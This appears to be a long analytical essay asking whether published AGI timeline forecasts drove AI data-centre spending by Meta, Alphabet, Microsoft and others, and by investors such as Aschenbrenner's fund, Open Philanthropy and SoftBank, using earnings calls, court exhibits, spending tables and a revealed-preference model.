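In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote in a post that the rest of the decade would probably be the "decisive period" for superintelligence (Fortune, 2025). The same day he told investors that it was coming "sooner rather than later", though it was probably still years away (Axios, *Meta shares soar 10% on big earnings beat*, 2025). In an interview quoted by the technology writer Siegler, he said Meta should "bet and act as if" superintelligence would be ready in two to three years, because there was "a shot at that".

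Mark Zuckerberg explained Meta's reasoning on a podcast in September. *It's not just Sam Altman warning about an AI bubble* (Lazarus, 2025) reports that he thought an AI bubble and a collapse were "definitely a possibility". He said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate. But if superintelligence was possible in three years and Meta had built as though it would take five, he said, the company would be out of position on the most important technology in history.

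A little arithmetic shows what the argument requires. Let p be the chance that superintelligence arrives early, L what Meta would lose by being unprepared for it, and W what Meta would waste by building early if it came late or never. Building early is the better bet when

p × L > (1 − p) × W

which is the same as

p > W / (W + L).

Zuckerberg's figure for W was about $200 billion. He gave none for L, but if it were $1 trillion, the threshold would be 200/1,200, or about 17%. A forecast that cut his estimate of p from 30% to 10% should then have changed his mind.

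But on Meta's October 2025 earnings call, he gave reasons to think W was much smaller. He said that some people expected superintelligence in a few years and others in five, seven or more, and that Meta should "aggressively front-load building capacity" to be ready for "the most optimistic cases". If superintelligence took longer, Meta would use the extra computing power for its recommendations and advertising, which he said were always short of computing power. Meta could rent out any that was left over, as he said outsiders were asking to do so almost every week. At worst, he said, Meta would have built a couple of years too soon, and would take some loss on ageing equipment and slow construction until it needed the extra capacity.

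Suppose those fallbacks cut the waste from $200 billion to $20 billion. The threshold then falls to 20/1,020, or about 2%, so the same drop in p from 30% to 10% doesn't change the decision. The better the fallbacks are, the less the forecast matters. Zuckerberg reassured investors that the plan was safe even if superintelligence came late, which made it harder to argue that an early date justified the plan.

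The fallbacks have a weakness that he didn't discuss. Meta can rent out spare chips at a good price only while other companies are short of them, and some of those companies are buying because they too expect rapid progress. If the whole industry came to expect slower progress at the same time, Meta would have more spare computing power just as other buyers wanted less of it. W would rise back towards $200 billion as p fell. An industry-wide change of view could therefore stop construction that would continue if only one company changed its mind.

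Longer timelines would also affect the two chief executives' arguments differently. Zuckerberg said Meta would put the chips to other uses before it slowed construction, so a two-year delay might hardly change its building plans. A ten-year delay would matter more, because the chips would be obsolete long before they were needed for superintelligence. Pichai's argument would hold under either delay, provided that people kept finding AI useful for ordinary things. However, his claim that the infrastructure has a long useful life is truer of buildings than of servers, which were the largest part of Alphabet's spending.

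Zuckerberg's October statement is better evidence than most public reasons because he made it before Meta had settled its 2026 budget, which Li said on the same call was still at an early stage. She also said that the new superintelligence laboratory's needs were growing faster than those of any other part of the company. An expectation about when advanced AI would arrive was therefore very probably a factor in one of the largest investment decisions in the world.

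It is much less clear whether a published forecast influenced Meta's spending. Zuckerberg referred to "some people" without naming a forecaster, and he could have formed his view by talking to the researchers he had just hired. In January 2026, the month after the AI Futures Project pushed its forecast date back, Meta announced that it would spend $115 to $135 billion that year, up from $72 billion in 2025. Either Zuckerberg paid no attention to that forecast or Meta's fallback plans had made it irrelevant.

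When Meta raised the range by $10 billion in April, it cited mainly higher component prices and, to a lesser extent, extra data-centre costs for later years. Alphabet attributed its own $5 billion increase that month to its purchase of Intersect, an energy and data-centre developer. Neither company mentioned any new expectation about AI's abilities. Reasons for a change are more informative than reasons for a total, because something must have happened to prompt the change.

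By its July 2026 earnings call, Meta was justifying construction mainly by demand. Zuckerberg said that there was "nowhere near enough compute" and that outsiders were offering Meta significantly more for its compute than it had cost. Li said that Meta was trying to get as much capacity as it could in 2026 and 2027. For 2028 and beyond, it was preparing buildings and networks but would choose servers later, so that it could adjust to "the pace of AI adoption".

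Superintelligence would arrive in 2028 on the three-year schedule that Zuckerberg had described on the podcast. Meta paid for some buildings and cables to keep the option of being ready by then, and put off the expensive part. A forecast could still influence that later decision, but Li said Meta would watch how many people were using AI.

### Why public reasons are weak evidence

Lawyers influence what companies publish. American securities law protects companies from some lawsuits over wrong predictions if they label the predictions and attach suitable warnings, which is why Meta's calls open with a warning. Even so, a signed contract is much safer to put in a filing than a date for superintelligence, because the company can prove that the contract exists. Microsoft leaves even its spending forecasts out of its filings and gives them on its calls instead. The absence of AI timelines from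 a filing is therefore poor evidence that the company's leaders didn't discuss them.

Podcasts and blog posts have the opposite bias. In the summer of 2025 Meta was offering researchers multi-million-dollar pay to join its superintelligence laboratory, and a chief executive recruiting for such a laboratory has a strong reason to say that superintelligence is close. Investors are a different audience. Meta's shares jumped in July 2025, when the talk of superintelligence came with strong results, and plunged in October, when it came with higher spending. By October 2026 Zuckerberg was saying "Our investments are paying off" (Gerut, 2026, *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). In that quarter Meta's capital expenditure exceeded the cash its business brought in by $2.1 billion. The shift from timelines to returns may reflect a change in Meta's thinking, or only in what its shareholders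 wanted to hear.

People also find reasons for decisions they have already made. Meta had committed to spending at least $600 billion in the United States by the end of 2028, a figure that included ordinary business costs and new staff, before Zuckerberg compared three years with five on the podcast. His comparison therefore defended an existing plan. It may also have been the original reason for the plan, but the interview cannot show that.

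### Prospectuses, pitch decks and trend charts

A company selling shares to the public for the first time must publish a prospectus, and the legal protection for predictions does not cover it. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia's chips, filed one in March 2025. It cited an estimate from Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, that the AI market it served would grow from $79 billion in 2023 to $399 billion in 2028. CoreWeave used this commercial market forecast to persuade buyers of the shares that it had room to grow.

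CoreWeave earned about 96% of its 2024 revenue from contracts in which customers had committed in advance, and Microsoft alone provided 62% of the total. An investor could therefore have ignored the market forecast and still had a case for buying, though the company's dependence on a single customer weakened that case.

Start-ups raising money privately can make bolder claims. In April 2023 the news site TechCrunch described a pitch deck in which Anthropic sought up to $5 billion over two years. Anthropic planned to spend about $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the best then available. It predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up afterwards. Anthropic used this forecast, which named specific years, to explain why investors should commit money immediately rather than wait.

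A pitch deck is promotional, so it is weak evidence of what Anthropic's founders privately believed, though better evidence of what they thought would persuade investors. Anthropic raised $450 million the following month, but the investors had also seen its models and staff, and no public evidence shows how much the prediction influenced them.

Published trend data appear more often in material that investment firms write about AI in general. In May 2025 the venture capital firm BOND issued a report of about 340 slides, which used Epoch AI's figures for the growth of training compute to show how fast the field was moving. In January 2026 another venture firm, Sequoia Capital, extended METR's trend in task length to predict when AI agents would manage a day's work and then a year's, and urged founders to build companies around such agents. Both documents show that investors use these measurements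 in sales arguments, but neither identifies an investment that the firm would have refused without them.

### Emails that became court exhibits

Lawsuits have forced some companies to disclose messages that executives wrote to one another, rather than to investors, before large decisions. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public several from 2017, when OpenAI was a small non-profit. In one, Ilya Sutskever, its research chief, told Musk that researchers could now join hundreds of processors for a single experiment, so the smallest cluster a laboratory needed to compete had become ten to a hundred times larger.

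OpenAI's leaders concluded that they would eventually need billions of dollars a year, far more than they could expect from donations. They spent much of that year discussing a for-profit company and set one up in 2019. The expectation about computing power came before the decision and gave a reason for it. But it was a forecast by researchers of what their own work would cost, not an outsider's prediction of when advanced AI would arrive. The exhibits are also selective, because each side's lawyers, and OpenAI in its blog posts, chose messages that helped their case.

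In June 2019, about six weeks before Microsoft announced a $1 billion investment in OpenAI, Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, emailed Satya Nadella, the chief executive, and Bill Gates. The email became public through the American government's antitrust case against Google. Scott said he had at first dismissed the game-playing systems of OpenAI and Google's DeepMind as stunts, but had become very worried once the same laboratories turned to language. Microsoft's engineers had needed about six months to reproduce one of Google's language models because their computers were inadequate. He thought Microsoft was years behind Google in the scale of its machine learning.

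Nadella forwarded the email to his finance chief, saying that it explained why he wanted to do the deal. His wording suggests that he already favoured the deal, so Scott may have reinforced that view more than he created it. Still, the email is stronger evidence than any earnings call, because it is an internal document from before the announcement and connects a reason to a particular investment. The reason was what Google's models could already do and how long Microsoft had taken to copy one. The court released the email with passages blacked out, and the legible parts contain no date for human-level AI.

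## Whether spending has followed the forecasts

If forecasts drive data-centre construction, companies should spend more after forecasters move their dates earlier and less after they move them later. Wachter and Wachter took the capital expenditure of the five biggest spenders from those companies' accounts and published plans. The table shows these figures alongside Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), as listed in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Each date is a median, meaning he thought AGI equally likely to come before or after it. AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks, though some of his early statements used looser definitions.

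| Year | Spending by the five companies | Change | Kokotajlo's median date for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | | 2029, then 2027 from December |
| 2023 | $150 billion | −3% | 2027 |
| 2024 | $226 billion | +51% | 2027 |
| 2025 | $381 billion | +69% | 2027 in January, 2028 by April, end of 2029 in August, about 2030 in November |
| 2026 | about $755 billion (expected) | +98% | December 2030 in January, then earlier |

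The spending figures are a rough measure of AI investment. They include Amazon's warehouses, and Amazon's spending fell by $11 billion in 2023 while the other four companies' spending rose from $91 billion to $97 billion. Microsoft's and Oracle's financial years end in the middle of the calendar year, so about half of what they report for 2025 was spent in 2024. The totals also leave out builders such as xAI and CoreWeave, which together spent about $38 billion in 2025.

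### Short forecasts before the boom

In January 2020 researchers at OpenAI published "scaling laws", formulas for how language models improve with more computing power and data. Early that year Kokotajlo's median forecast was around 2050. By November he put the chance that a "point of no return" would come by 2030 at about 50%. Yet the five companies spent no more in 2023 than in 2022. Few people with large budgets were reading Kokotajlo in 2020, so this is weak evidence about what a famous forecast can do. But anyone looking for a reason to build early could already have cited the scaling laws.

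Forecasters on Metaculus revised their forecast by much more in 2022 and early 2023. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, their date for general AI moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 within a year. The companies' total spending dipped over the same period and then grew by half in 2024.

A delay of a year or two between forecast and spending would fit those figures, but so would a response to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Its success gave every cloud company a commercial reason to buy chips. Both ChatGPT and the new forecasts came before the boom, so the order of events doesn't show how much each contributed. Kokotajlo's own forecast date did not change between December 2022 and January 2025, while annual spending rose by almost half, so his forecast could explain that rise only if more people had come to believe it.

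### The postponement of 2025

Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo pushed his median forecast back by about two and a half years. Eli Lifland moved his from 2031 to 2035. On Metaculus, the median answer to *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030 in late February 2025 and July 2032 by 9 August. It was August 2032 in a copy of the site that the Longterm Wiki kept from early 2026. Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* describes opinion well beyond these groups swinging towards short timelines after OpenAI's first reasoning models, then back in the second half of 2025.

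An executive who followed the story in the newspapers would have thought the delay was longer than it was. The AI Futures Project complained that newspapers including the Guardian had compared 2027, the year it once thought most likely, with the output of a new model, although Kokotajlo's median had already been 2028 when AI 2027 came out.

If companies were building because of AI 2027, as Marcus implied, they had good reason to reconsider once its lead author pushed back his predicted date.

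Meta, Alphabet and Amazon planned to spend more in early 2026, when Kokotajlo's published forecast date was the latest it had been in five years. The plans they announced between late January and 5 February added up to about $505 billion for the year at the middle of their ranges, compared with the $295 billion they spent in 2025. Microsoft also committed more money. The value of leases it had signed but that had not yet begun, which reflects decisions sooner than capital expenditure does, rose from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $155.1 billion in December and $196.6 billion by March 2026.

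This is fairly good evidence that the companies were not following the AI Futures Project or Metaculus, but much weaker evidence about expectations inside the companies. The AI Futures Project noted in April 2026 that some company researchers it respected had kept their short timelines and were "doubling down". An executive who listened to those researchers would have had no later forecast to react to.

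AI was also improving while the published forecast dates were furthest away. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls that the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and reversed his view two months later. Companies were setting their 2026 budgets in those months. They may have raised those budgets because of what the new agents could do, before forecasters shortened their timelines in the spring.

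On 2 April 2026 the AI Futures Project brought its forecast dates forward. Lifland's median for an automated coder moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, and both forecasters' dates for AGI moved about a year and a half earlier. Alphabet and Meta raised their spending plans later that month, but the main reasons they gave were an acquisition and higher component prices rather than the new forecasts.

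### November 2026

On 10 November 2026 Lifland and colleagues shortened their forecasts much more sharply. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65%. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up research as much as it now seemed to be. Their biggest reason for the change was METR's report on the pace of progress at Anthropic. Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that the forecasting group Sentinel had also brought its date for superhuman AI forward, from 2031 to about 2028. Mowshowitz (2026) collected further revisions and the views of many sceptics in *Quickly, There’s No Time*. One of the revisions came from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expected superintelligence by 2030.

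That same week, some people on Wall Street were becoming more cautious about spending. Ma (2026), in *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year*, reported on a note by Vicky Redwood of the consultancy Capital Economics. The largest cloud companies were on course to spend about $800 billion in 2026, and many forecasters expected $1 trillion or more in 2027 and for several years afterwards. Redwood expected spending to grow more slowly in 2027 and fall by around 10% in 2028. She calculated that yearly AI revenue from outside customers would have to grow tenfold by 2030 to justify the spending.

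On 11 November the investor Stephanie Link told CNBC that spending on data centres by 2030 might come to $3 to $4 trillion, not the $7 trillion her firm had projected. *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) presents this as Wall Street trimming its forecasts, but gives no other example. The top of Link's range, spread over the four years from 2027, would be about $1 trillion a year, which implies that spending stops growing rather than collapses.

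Redwood and the AI Futures Project were forecasting different things. Redwood doubted that customers would pay enough, and expected AI to add about 1% a year to American productivity. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project were estimating what AI would be able to do. The two forecasts are hard to reconcile, because AI that could automate white-collar work in 2027 might well bring in ten times as much revenue. But Redwood's note cannot have been a response to the AI Futures Project's forecast, because it came out four days earlier.

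The companies will announce their 2027 budgets early in the new year. A large increase would not show that the November forecasts had caused it, because boards could also have relied on METR's report or their own engineers. A cut would be ambiguous too, because Lifland and colleagues used their forecast to argue for an industry-wide pause, and a board that took the whole post seriously might build less.

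### Too few reversals and too long a delay

Total spending has risen every year since 2023, so any forecast that moved to an earlier date in that time was followed by higher spending, whether or not it had any influence. Only a move to later dates can count against the idea that forecasts drive spending. There has been one large move of that kind since the boom began, and it lasted about a year.

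Large data centres take longer than that to plan, connect to the grid and build. Companies decided on much of their 2026 spending in 2024 and early 2025, when published timelines were short. A forecaster's change of mind in August 2025 might not affect total spending until 2027, and forecasters have since changed their minds again. Companies that expected forecasts to keep shifting would have had good reason to ignore this change.

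Even a real effect could be too small to detect. Suppose companies can still change 25% of their spending once the year has begun, and that forecasts of a later arrival for AI lead them to cut that portion by 10%. On a total of $755 billion, the cut would be about $19 billion, which is less than the $20 billion gap between the low and high ends of Meta's first spending range for 2026.

The totals also cannot show what companies would have spent if forecasts had been different. Planned spending almost doubled in 2026, but it might have grown faster, or at the same rate, if Kokotajlo had kept his forecast date at 2028.

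### What companies must believe

Wachter and Wachter instead ask how productive the companies must think AI is for their spending to make sense. Economists call this approach revealed preference because it infers beliefs from how people spend their money, not from what they say.

In the Wachters' model, a company keeps adding equipment until the last dollar's worth earns just enough to cover its wear and the return that investors require. AI equipment lasts about four years, so it loses 25% of its value a year, and the Wachters assume a required return of 15%. The last dollar's worth must therefore earn 40 cents a year. If AI becomes more productive, each server earns more, and the most profitable amount of equipment rises in proportion. The Wachters can therefore infer how productive companies think AI is from how much equipment they choose to own.

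The starting point is 2022. The Wachters treat that year's $155 billion as just enough to replace the quarter of the equipment that wore out, which puts the total stock at 155 ÷ 0.25 = $620 billion. From 2024 to 2027 they expect the companies to invest 226 + 381 + 755 + 1,090 = $2,452 billion. If productivity has been multiplied by m, then

2,452 = 620 × [0.25 + (m − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × m]

Inside the brackets, 0.25 is one year of replacing the old equipment, m − 1 is the expansion, and the rest is three years of replacing equipment in the larger stock. Solving the equation gives m ≈ 2.7, so the companies break even only if AI equipment and the know-how behind it have become about 2.7 times as productive as before the boom. More than half of the $2,452 billion pays for replacing worn-out equipment.

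The required return cancels out of this calculation, so a different guess would not change the answer. Other assumptions do affect it. The $1,090 billion for 2027 is the Wachters' own estimate, and if spending that year only matched 2026, the equation would give about 2.4. If equipment lasted six years instead of four, it would give about 2.3.

The Wachters also applied the equation to each company. The implied jump is 2.0 for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle. Meta's chief executive has talked about superintelligence more than the others, yet Meta's spending implies a smaller jump than three of its rivals' spending does. This fits poorly with the idea that belief in an early date explains who spends most. However, the figures depend heavily on how much each company was spending at the start, and Oracle spent only $5 billion in 2022.

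### Where forecasts enter the model

For the years after 2027, the Wachters assume a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in each of 2029 and 2030.

| Further jumps | Chance | Extra growth by 2030, in percentage points | AI's share of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5 | 8% |
| One | 50% | 20 | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58 | 39% |

The extra growth is a cumulative total, on top of what the economy would have achieved anyway. Before the boom, AI's share was about 3%.

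Only the bottom of that range comes from investment data. The Wachters assumed the 50% because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty. They justify the years with published forecasts, including Metaculus and Katja Grace's survey of researchers, and compare their scenarios with predictions by Dario Amodei and Elon Musk. It would therefore be circular to cite the 58 points as evidence that companies' spending confirms those forecasts.

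One of these inputs also looks wrong. The Wachters give a median of about 2028 for the Metaculus question on general AI, as of March 2026. The Longterm Wiki's copy from about that time lists August 2032 for that question and April 2028 for an easier one about "weakly general" AI, so the Wachters seem to have used the date for the easier question. The error does not affect the jump of 2.7, but it weakens the case for placing the further jumps in 2029 and 2030. The Wachters argue that their broad results do not depend on the exact years.

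The model also shows how a forecast could raise spending without any change in the technology. Companies must build before they know whether the next jump will come, so a higher chance of one justifies owning more equipment in advance. When the chance rises from nearly zero to 50% in 2028, the best stock of equipment grows by about $1.3 trillion, from $1.669 trillion to $2.966 trillion, although AI is no more productive than it was the year before. A forecast that persuaded companies to raise their estimate by that much would have caused the extra investment.

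The Wachters assume that this change comes as a surprise in 2028 and did not influence earlier spending, which they admit is unrealistic. If the companies expected further jumps all along, part of their spending since 2024 was preparation for those jumps. If they saw a 50% chance of another equal jump, the model's equations would justify the same stock of equipment with a present jump of only about 1.9. The spending data fit either account, so they do not distinguish confidence in today's AI from belief in a forecast.

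The inferred beliefs warrant caution for two further reasons. Managers may be mistaken, as they were when telecommunications companies laid far too much optical fibre in the late 1990s. And when several companies each hope to win most of a market, together they can build more than any consistent set of beliefs would support. The Wachters write that if the productivity gain fails to appear, this will be "the largest misallocation of capital in history". Their method estimates what the companies would have to believe for the spending to pay, but it does not identify where those beliefs came from, which could have been a scenario, salespeople or the companies' own engineers.

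### Finance, rivalry, revenue and orders

Cheap finance is the weakest of the other explanations for when the boom began. The Federal Reserve kept its main interest rate above 5% from the middle of 2023 until September 2024, just as spending took off, and the companies paid for most of the early building with their own cash. *AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift to borrowing as that cash ran down. AI companies raised $79 billion from bonds in 2023 and $243 billion in 2025, and by then they also owed about $200 billion to private lenders. Easy borrowing has helped the boom continue. Treasury yields fell by roughly a tenth of a percentage point around model releases, which was too little to contribute much to the boom.

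Rivalry explains why the spending continued better than why it began. The same companies were already competing in 2023, when their combined spending did not grow. But in 2025, when forecasters pushed back their AI dates, none of the companies cut its plans, perhaps because each feared falling behind if it cut alone and the original dates turned out to be right.

The timing of spending best fits revenue and orders. Spending rose sharply after ChatGPT showed that people would pay for AI, and it kept growing through the postponement, as did sales. Thoelcke reports that by November 2026 CoreWeave had about $132.5 billion of orders still to deliver and was largely sold out through 2027. Oracle had a backlog of $664 billion, was using 97.9% of its AI chips and had renewed expiring contracts at prices 20% higher.

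The most telling evidence is that CoreWeave's prices for two earlier generations of Nvidia chips rose by 30 to 50% in a single quarter. A customer preparing only for superintelligence in 2030 would have little use for an ageing chip today, so the increase suggests a shortage of computing power for current work. However, some of those customers are AI companies spending their investors' money, and a forecast may have persuaded those investors.

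Current revenue cannot justify all of the spending, as Redwood's tenfold figure shows. Companies that build before the revenue arrives are relying on a forecast of demand, which their own sales departments may have made.

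## Investors and donors who act openly on forecasts

Cloud companies rarely name the forecast behind a budget, but a few investors and donors have published theirs. Leopold Aschenbrenner runs a hedge fund named after his own forecast. The foundation Open Philanthropy estimated the odds of advanced AI before it made large grants, and Masayoshi Son of SoftBank has given dates for superintelligence to explain his investments. These statements show that they had a forecast in mind, but it is harder to tell whether they would have acted differently if they had forecast a different date, or whether someone else would have supplied the money.

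### The Situational Awareness fund

Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, two months after OpenAI fired him. On the essay's website, he announced an investment firm focused on AGI, with money from Patrick and John Collison, founders of the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. The firm started with roughly $225 million, according to TIKR, an investment research service.

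The newsletter article *How Leopold Aschenbrenner Turned an AI Manifesto Into a $13.7 Billion Bet* explains how the fund's holdings follow from the essay. If AGI arrives by 2027, demand for computing power will soar, and demand for electricity will grow faster than the grid can supply it. The fund therefore invested in companies that controlled what it expected to become scarce. *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the fund's largest disclosed holding was Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells. The fund also invested in Bitcoin miners, whose sites already had the electricity supply that AI data centres need. Later it held makers of memory chips, such as SK Hynix and SanDisk, and bet against software companies.

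Large American investment firms must disclose their US-listed holdings every quarter, on a form called a 13F.

| Date of holdings | Disclosed value |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | $5.5 billion |
| 31 March 2026 | $13.7 billion |
| 30 June 2026 | $20.2 billion |
| 30 September 2026 | $1.6 billion |

These totals are a poor guide to the fund's real size. Beren (2026) explains in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI Fund Cut Its Reported Holdings 92% in One Quarter* that a 13F counts an option at the full value of the underlying shares and leaves out cash, private companies and bets against shares. Options made up about $1 billion of the September total. The largest holding was a $441 million stake in SharonAI, an Australian company that rents out AI chips.

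The hedge fund Situational Awareness collapsed in July 2026. Its main holdings fell sharply after investors began to worry about the cost of the AI build-out and higher borrowing costs, according to Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy (2026), in *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness’s Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI*. The fund had bought many of these holdings with borrowed money, and its banks demanded cash. The Chinese financial journalist 张, in *华尔街“AI股神”7月单月亏67%，清仓后致信道歉*, reported that the investment firm Citadel took over about $16 billion of shares at a discount in less than 36 hours. CNBC's Hugh Son (2026), in *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund*, put the fund's assets at $45 billion at their peak and around $10 billion after the sale.

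The fund lost 65% in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year to September, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*. Prajan (2026), in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, puts its first-half gain at 439%, so a dollar invested in January had grown to $5.39 by the end of June and fallen to about $1.89 by the end of September. A client who joined at the end of June had lost about two thirds of their money.

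None of this refutes the essay, whose forecast was holding up fairly well when the fund nearly failed. Prajan quotes a New Yorker profile that credits Aschenbrenner with foreseeing AI infrastructure spending on the scale of the US defence budget and trouble for software firms. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach found the essay's forecasts about computing and energy more convincing than those about politics.

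### How much the date mattered to the fund

The essay came out before the fund made its trades, but Aschenbrenner may already have decided to start a fund when he published it. A profile in Fortune (2025) describes the essay and the fund as launching together, and some former colleagues suspected that he had been preparing for the fund while still at OpenAI. Friedman reportedly got to know him through a blog post in 2023, and Patrick Collison had met him in 2021, so knowing him may have influenced their decisions to invest more than the essay did. The veteran hedge fund investor Graham Duncan is a better example of the essay's influence. He told Fortune that he found it "provocative", and he invested his own money and became an adviser to the fund.

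Anyone who expected AI to keep using more electricity had a reason to buy shares in Bloom Energy, even if they didn't expect AGI in 2027. The date mattered more to the borrowing, which reportedly reached 400%. If that means $4 of shares for every $1 of clients' money, a 25% fall in the shares would lose the clients all their money. Only someone confident that prices would rise soon, without a deep fall first, should have taken that risk.

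If the forecast date had determined the amount of borrowing, a bolder forecast should have led to more borrowing. In a letter of more than 160 pages sent to clients in November 2026, Aschenbrenner predicted "full-on superintelligence" in 2028. According to 凤凰网's *AI股神”167页投资信引爆硅谷，马斯克亲自下场点评* (2026), a report from a Chinese news site, he also forecast that OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning more than $1 trillion a year in revenue by the end of 2027. Professional investors generally expected $120 to $200 billion from Anthropic alone by then. Aschenbrenner admitted that he had assumed the curve behind his dates for the automation of Anthropic's research rather than fitting it to data.

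Yet Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*, reported that by then the fund had stopped borrowing and suspended its bets against shares. It was also closed to new money and looking for a chief risk officer. July's losses had led Aschenbrenner to take less risk, even though his forecast favoured taking more.

### Where the fund's money went

A former strategist in the effective altruism movement, which has long funded work on AI risk, told Fortune that the story of a race to AGI "becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy". The strategist added that a fund the size of Aschenbrenner's was "meaningfully providing capital".

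That overstates what most of the fund's purchases did. When a fund buys Bloom Energy shares on the stock market, the money goes to the previous shareholder. Bloom benefits only if demand raises the share price and it then sells new shares. Investments in private companies can give those companies money directly. The fund held a stake in Anthropic, and *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (晓静, 2026) also lists Fluidstack, a computing company, among the fund's investments. In July the fund agreed to sell the Anthropic stake for $3.5 billion, then backed out. It had paid far less for the stake, whose value had grown almost fifteenfold by November.

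Other investors copied Aschenbrenner's fund, so it could influence more money than it manages. Duncan, an adviser to the fund, told Fortune that after DeepSeek's R1 alarmed investors in January 2025, a major technology fund reportedly kept its shares because an analyst said "Leopold says it's fine". If the story is accurate, Aschenbrenner's opinion changed another investor's decision. But Duncan's account is second-hand, and the opinion was about a Chinese model, not the date of AGI.

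Traders can bet against a fund's holdings as well as copy them. Aschenbrenner partly blamed July's losses on traders who had done so, and compared the episode to a bank run, as in Merton's example. Traders who expect a fund to sell have a reason to sell first, which lowers prices and forces the fund to sell. Shares in the fund's portfolio rose after news of the Citadel deal, which fits that account. Other traders' belief that the fund was about to run out of cash may therefore be the most plausible self-fulfilling forecast in its history.

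### Open Philanthropy and biological anchors

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, mainly gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In May 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran it, put the chance of "transformative" AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He meant AI that would change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Because of this forecast, he made the risks of AI a major priority, and in 2017 the foundation granted OpenAI $30 million over three years.

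The forecast clearly came before the decision, which depended on it to some extent. A donor who thought such AI was a century away would have had little reason to hurry. But Karnofsky was willing to act on only a modest chance that it would arrive within two decades, so moving the most likely date by five years probably wouldn't have changed his decision.

Open Philanthropy's best-known forecast came later, in 2020, when Ajeya Cotra, who worked there, completed a draft of the "biological anchors" model. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system, using biological yardsticks such as the computation a human brain performs while growing up, or that performed by all of evolution. The model then estimated when someone would be able and willing to pay for that much computation, with cheaper chips, better algorithms and rising investment as inputs.

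The model's median date for transformative AI was about 2050. AI had already been a priority for four years when the model appeared. In 2021 Karnofsky used the model and other research to estimate a more than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. He had made almost the same estimate in 2016, also for the period to 2036. The model added a much more detailed argument for a belief that was already guiding grants.

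In 2022 Cotra moved her own median to about 2040. A change of ten years could affect which grants make sense, because funding a student's doctorate takes much longer to produce results than hiring an experienced engineer, but it is hard to identify a grant that depended on the change. It is also hard to trace how the foundation's other forecasts are used. *Powerful Predictions*, a survey of who uses AI forecasts by the blog Forecasting AI Futures, notes that Open Philanthropy predicts the results of its grants and checks those predictions afterwards. Open Philanthropy had also commissioned a long list of questions about AI from the consultancy Arb Research, but the blogger found no public record of anyone using them.

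By 2023 Open Philanthropy had given a little over $300 million to reduce risks from AI, roughly what the five largest data-centre builders spent in a day that year. Most of it paid for research and policy work, which does little to speed up construction. But few other donors were interested in the subject in 2016, so much of that work would probably have gone unfunded without Open Philanthropy. Forecasts may therefore have made more difference per dollar here than anywhere on Wall Street.

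### Anthropic's first investors

Anthropic raised $124 million in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had funded research on AI risk for years, led the round, and Moskovitz also invested. In 2022 the company raised another $580 million, most of it from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX.

In September 2022, two months before FTX collapsed, its charity, the Future Fund, published an estimate that AGI had a 20% chance of arriving by 2043. The fund, where Aschenbrenner then worked, offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that substantially changed its views on AI. Hardly any investor has stated so openly what would change its mind.

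The charity and the exchange made decisions differently, and the investment in Anthropic came before the charity published its odds. Still, people close to the largest early investor thought AGI would probably take more than 20 years, so the investment does not seem to have required a belief that AGI would arrive soon. A small chance of enormous consequences, together with some confidence in the founders, would have been enough reason to invest.

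Anthropic's founders had built some of OpenAI's most important models, so ordinary venture capital firms would probably have backed them too, though perhaps with less money because the company had nothing to sell. Google had invested by early 2023. The main effect of the investors who believed the forecasts may have been to let Anthropic train large models about a year sooner.

### Masayoshi Son's dates

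In February 2017 Masayoshi Son told a telecommunications conference that superintelligence would arrive within about 30 years, and that this was why he was in a hurry to raise money. He was then assembling SoftBank's Vision Fund, which raised nearly $100 billion. The fund later invested heavily in Uber and in WeWork, which rented out office space.

In June 2024 Masayoshi Son, SoftBank's chief executive, told shareholders that AI 10,000 times as intelligent as people would arrive within ten years. SoftBank put $30 billion into OpenAI in 2025 and took charge of financing Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years.

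His date had moved from about 2047 to about 2034, but he was in a hurry either way. The forecast could justify investing in both shared offices and data centres, so it does not determine much by itself. The earlier date may help explain why he switched to AI infrastructure, but ChatGPT's success in the meantime helps explain it too. His speeches were also meant to win over people with money. OpenAI had other willing investors, but very few could have supplied $30 billion, so his conviction probably made some spending happen sooner.

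### People who publish the forecasts they believe

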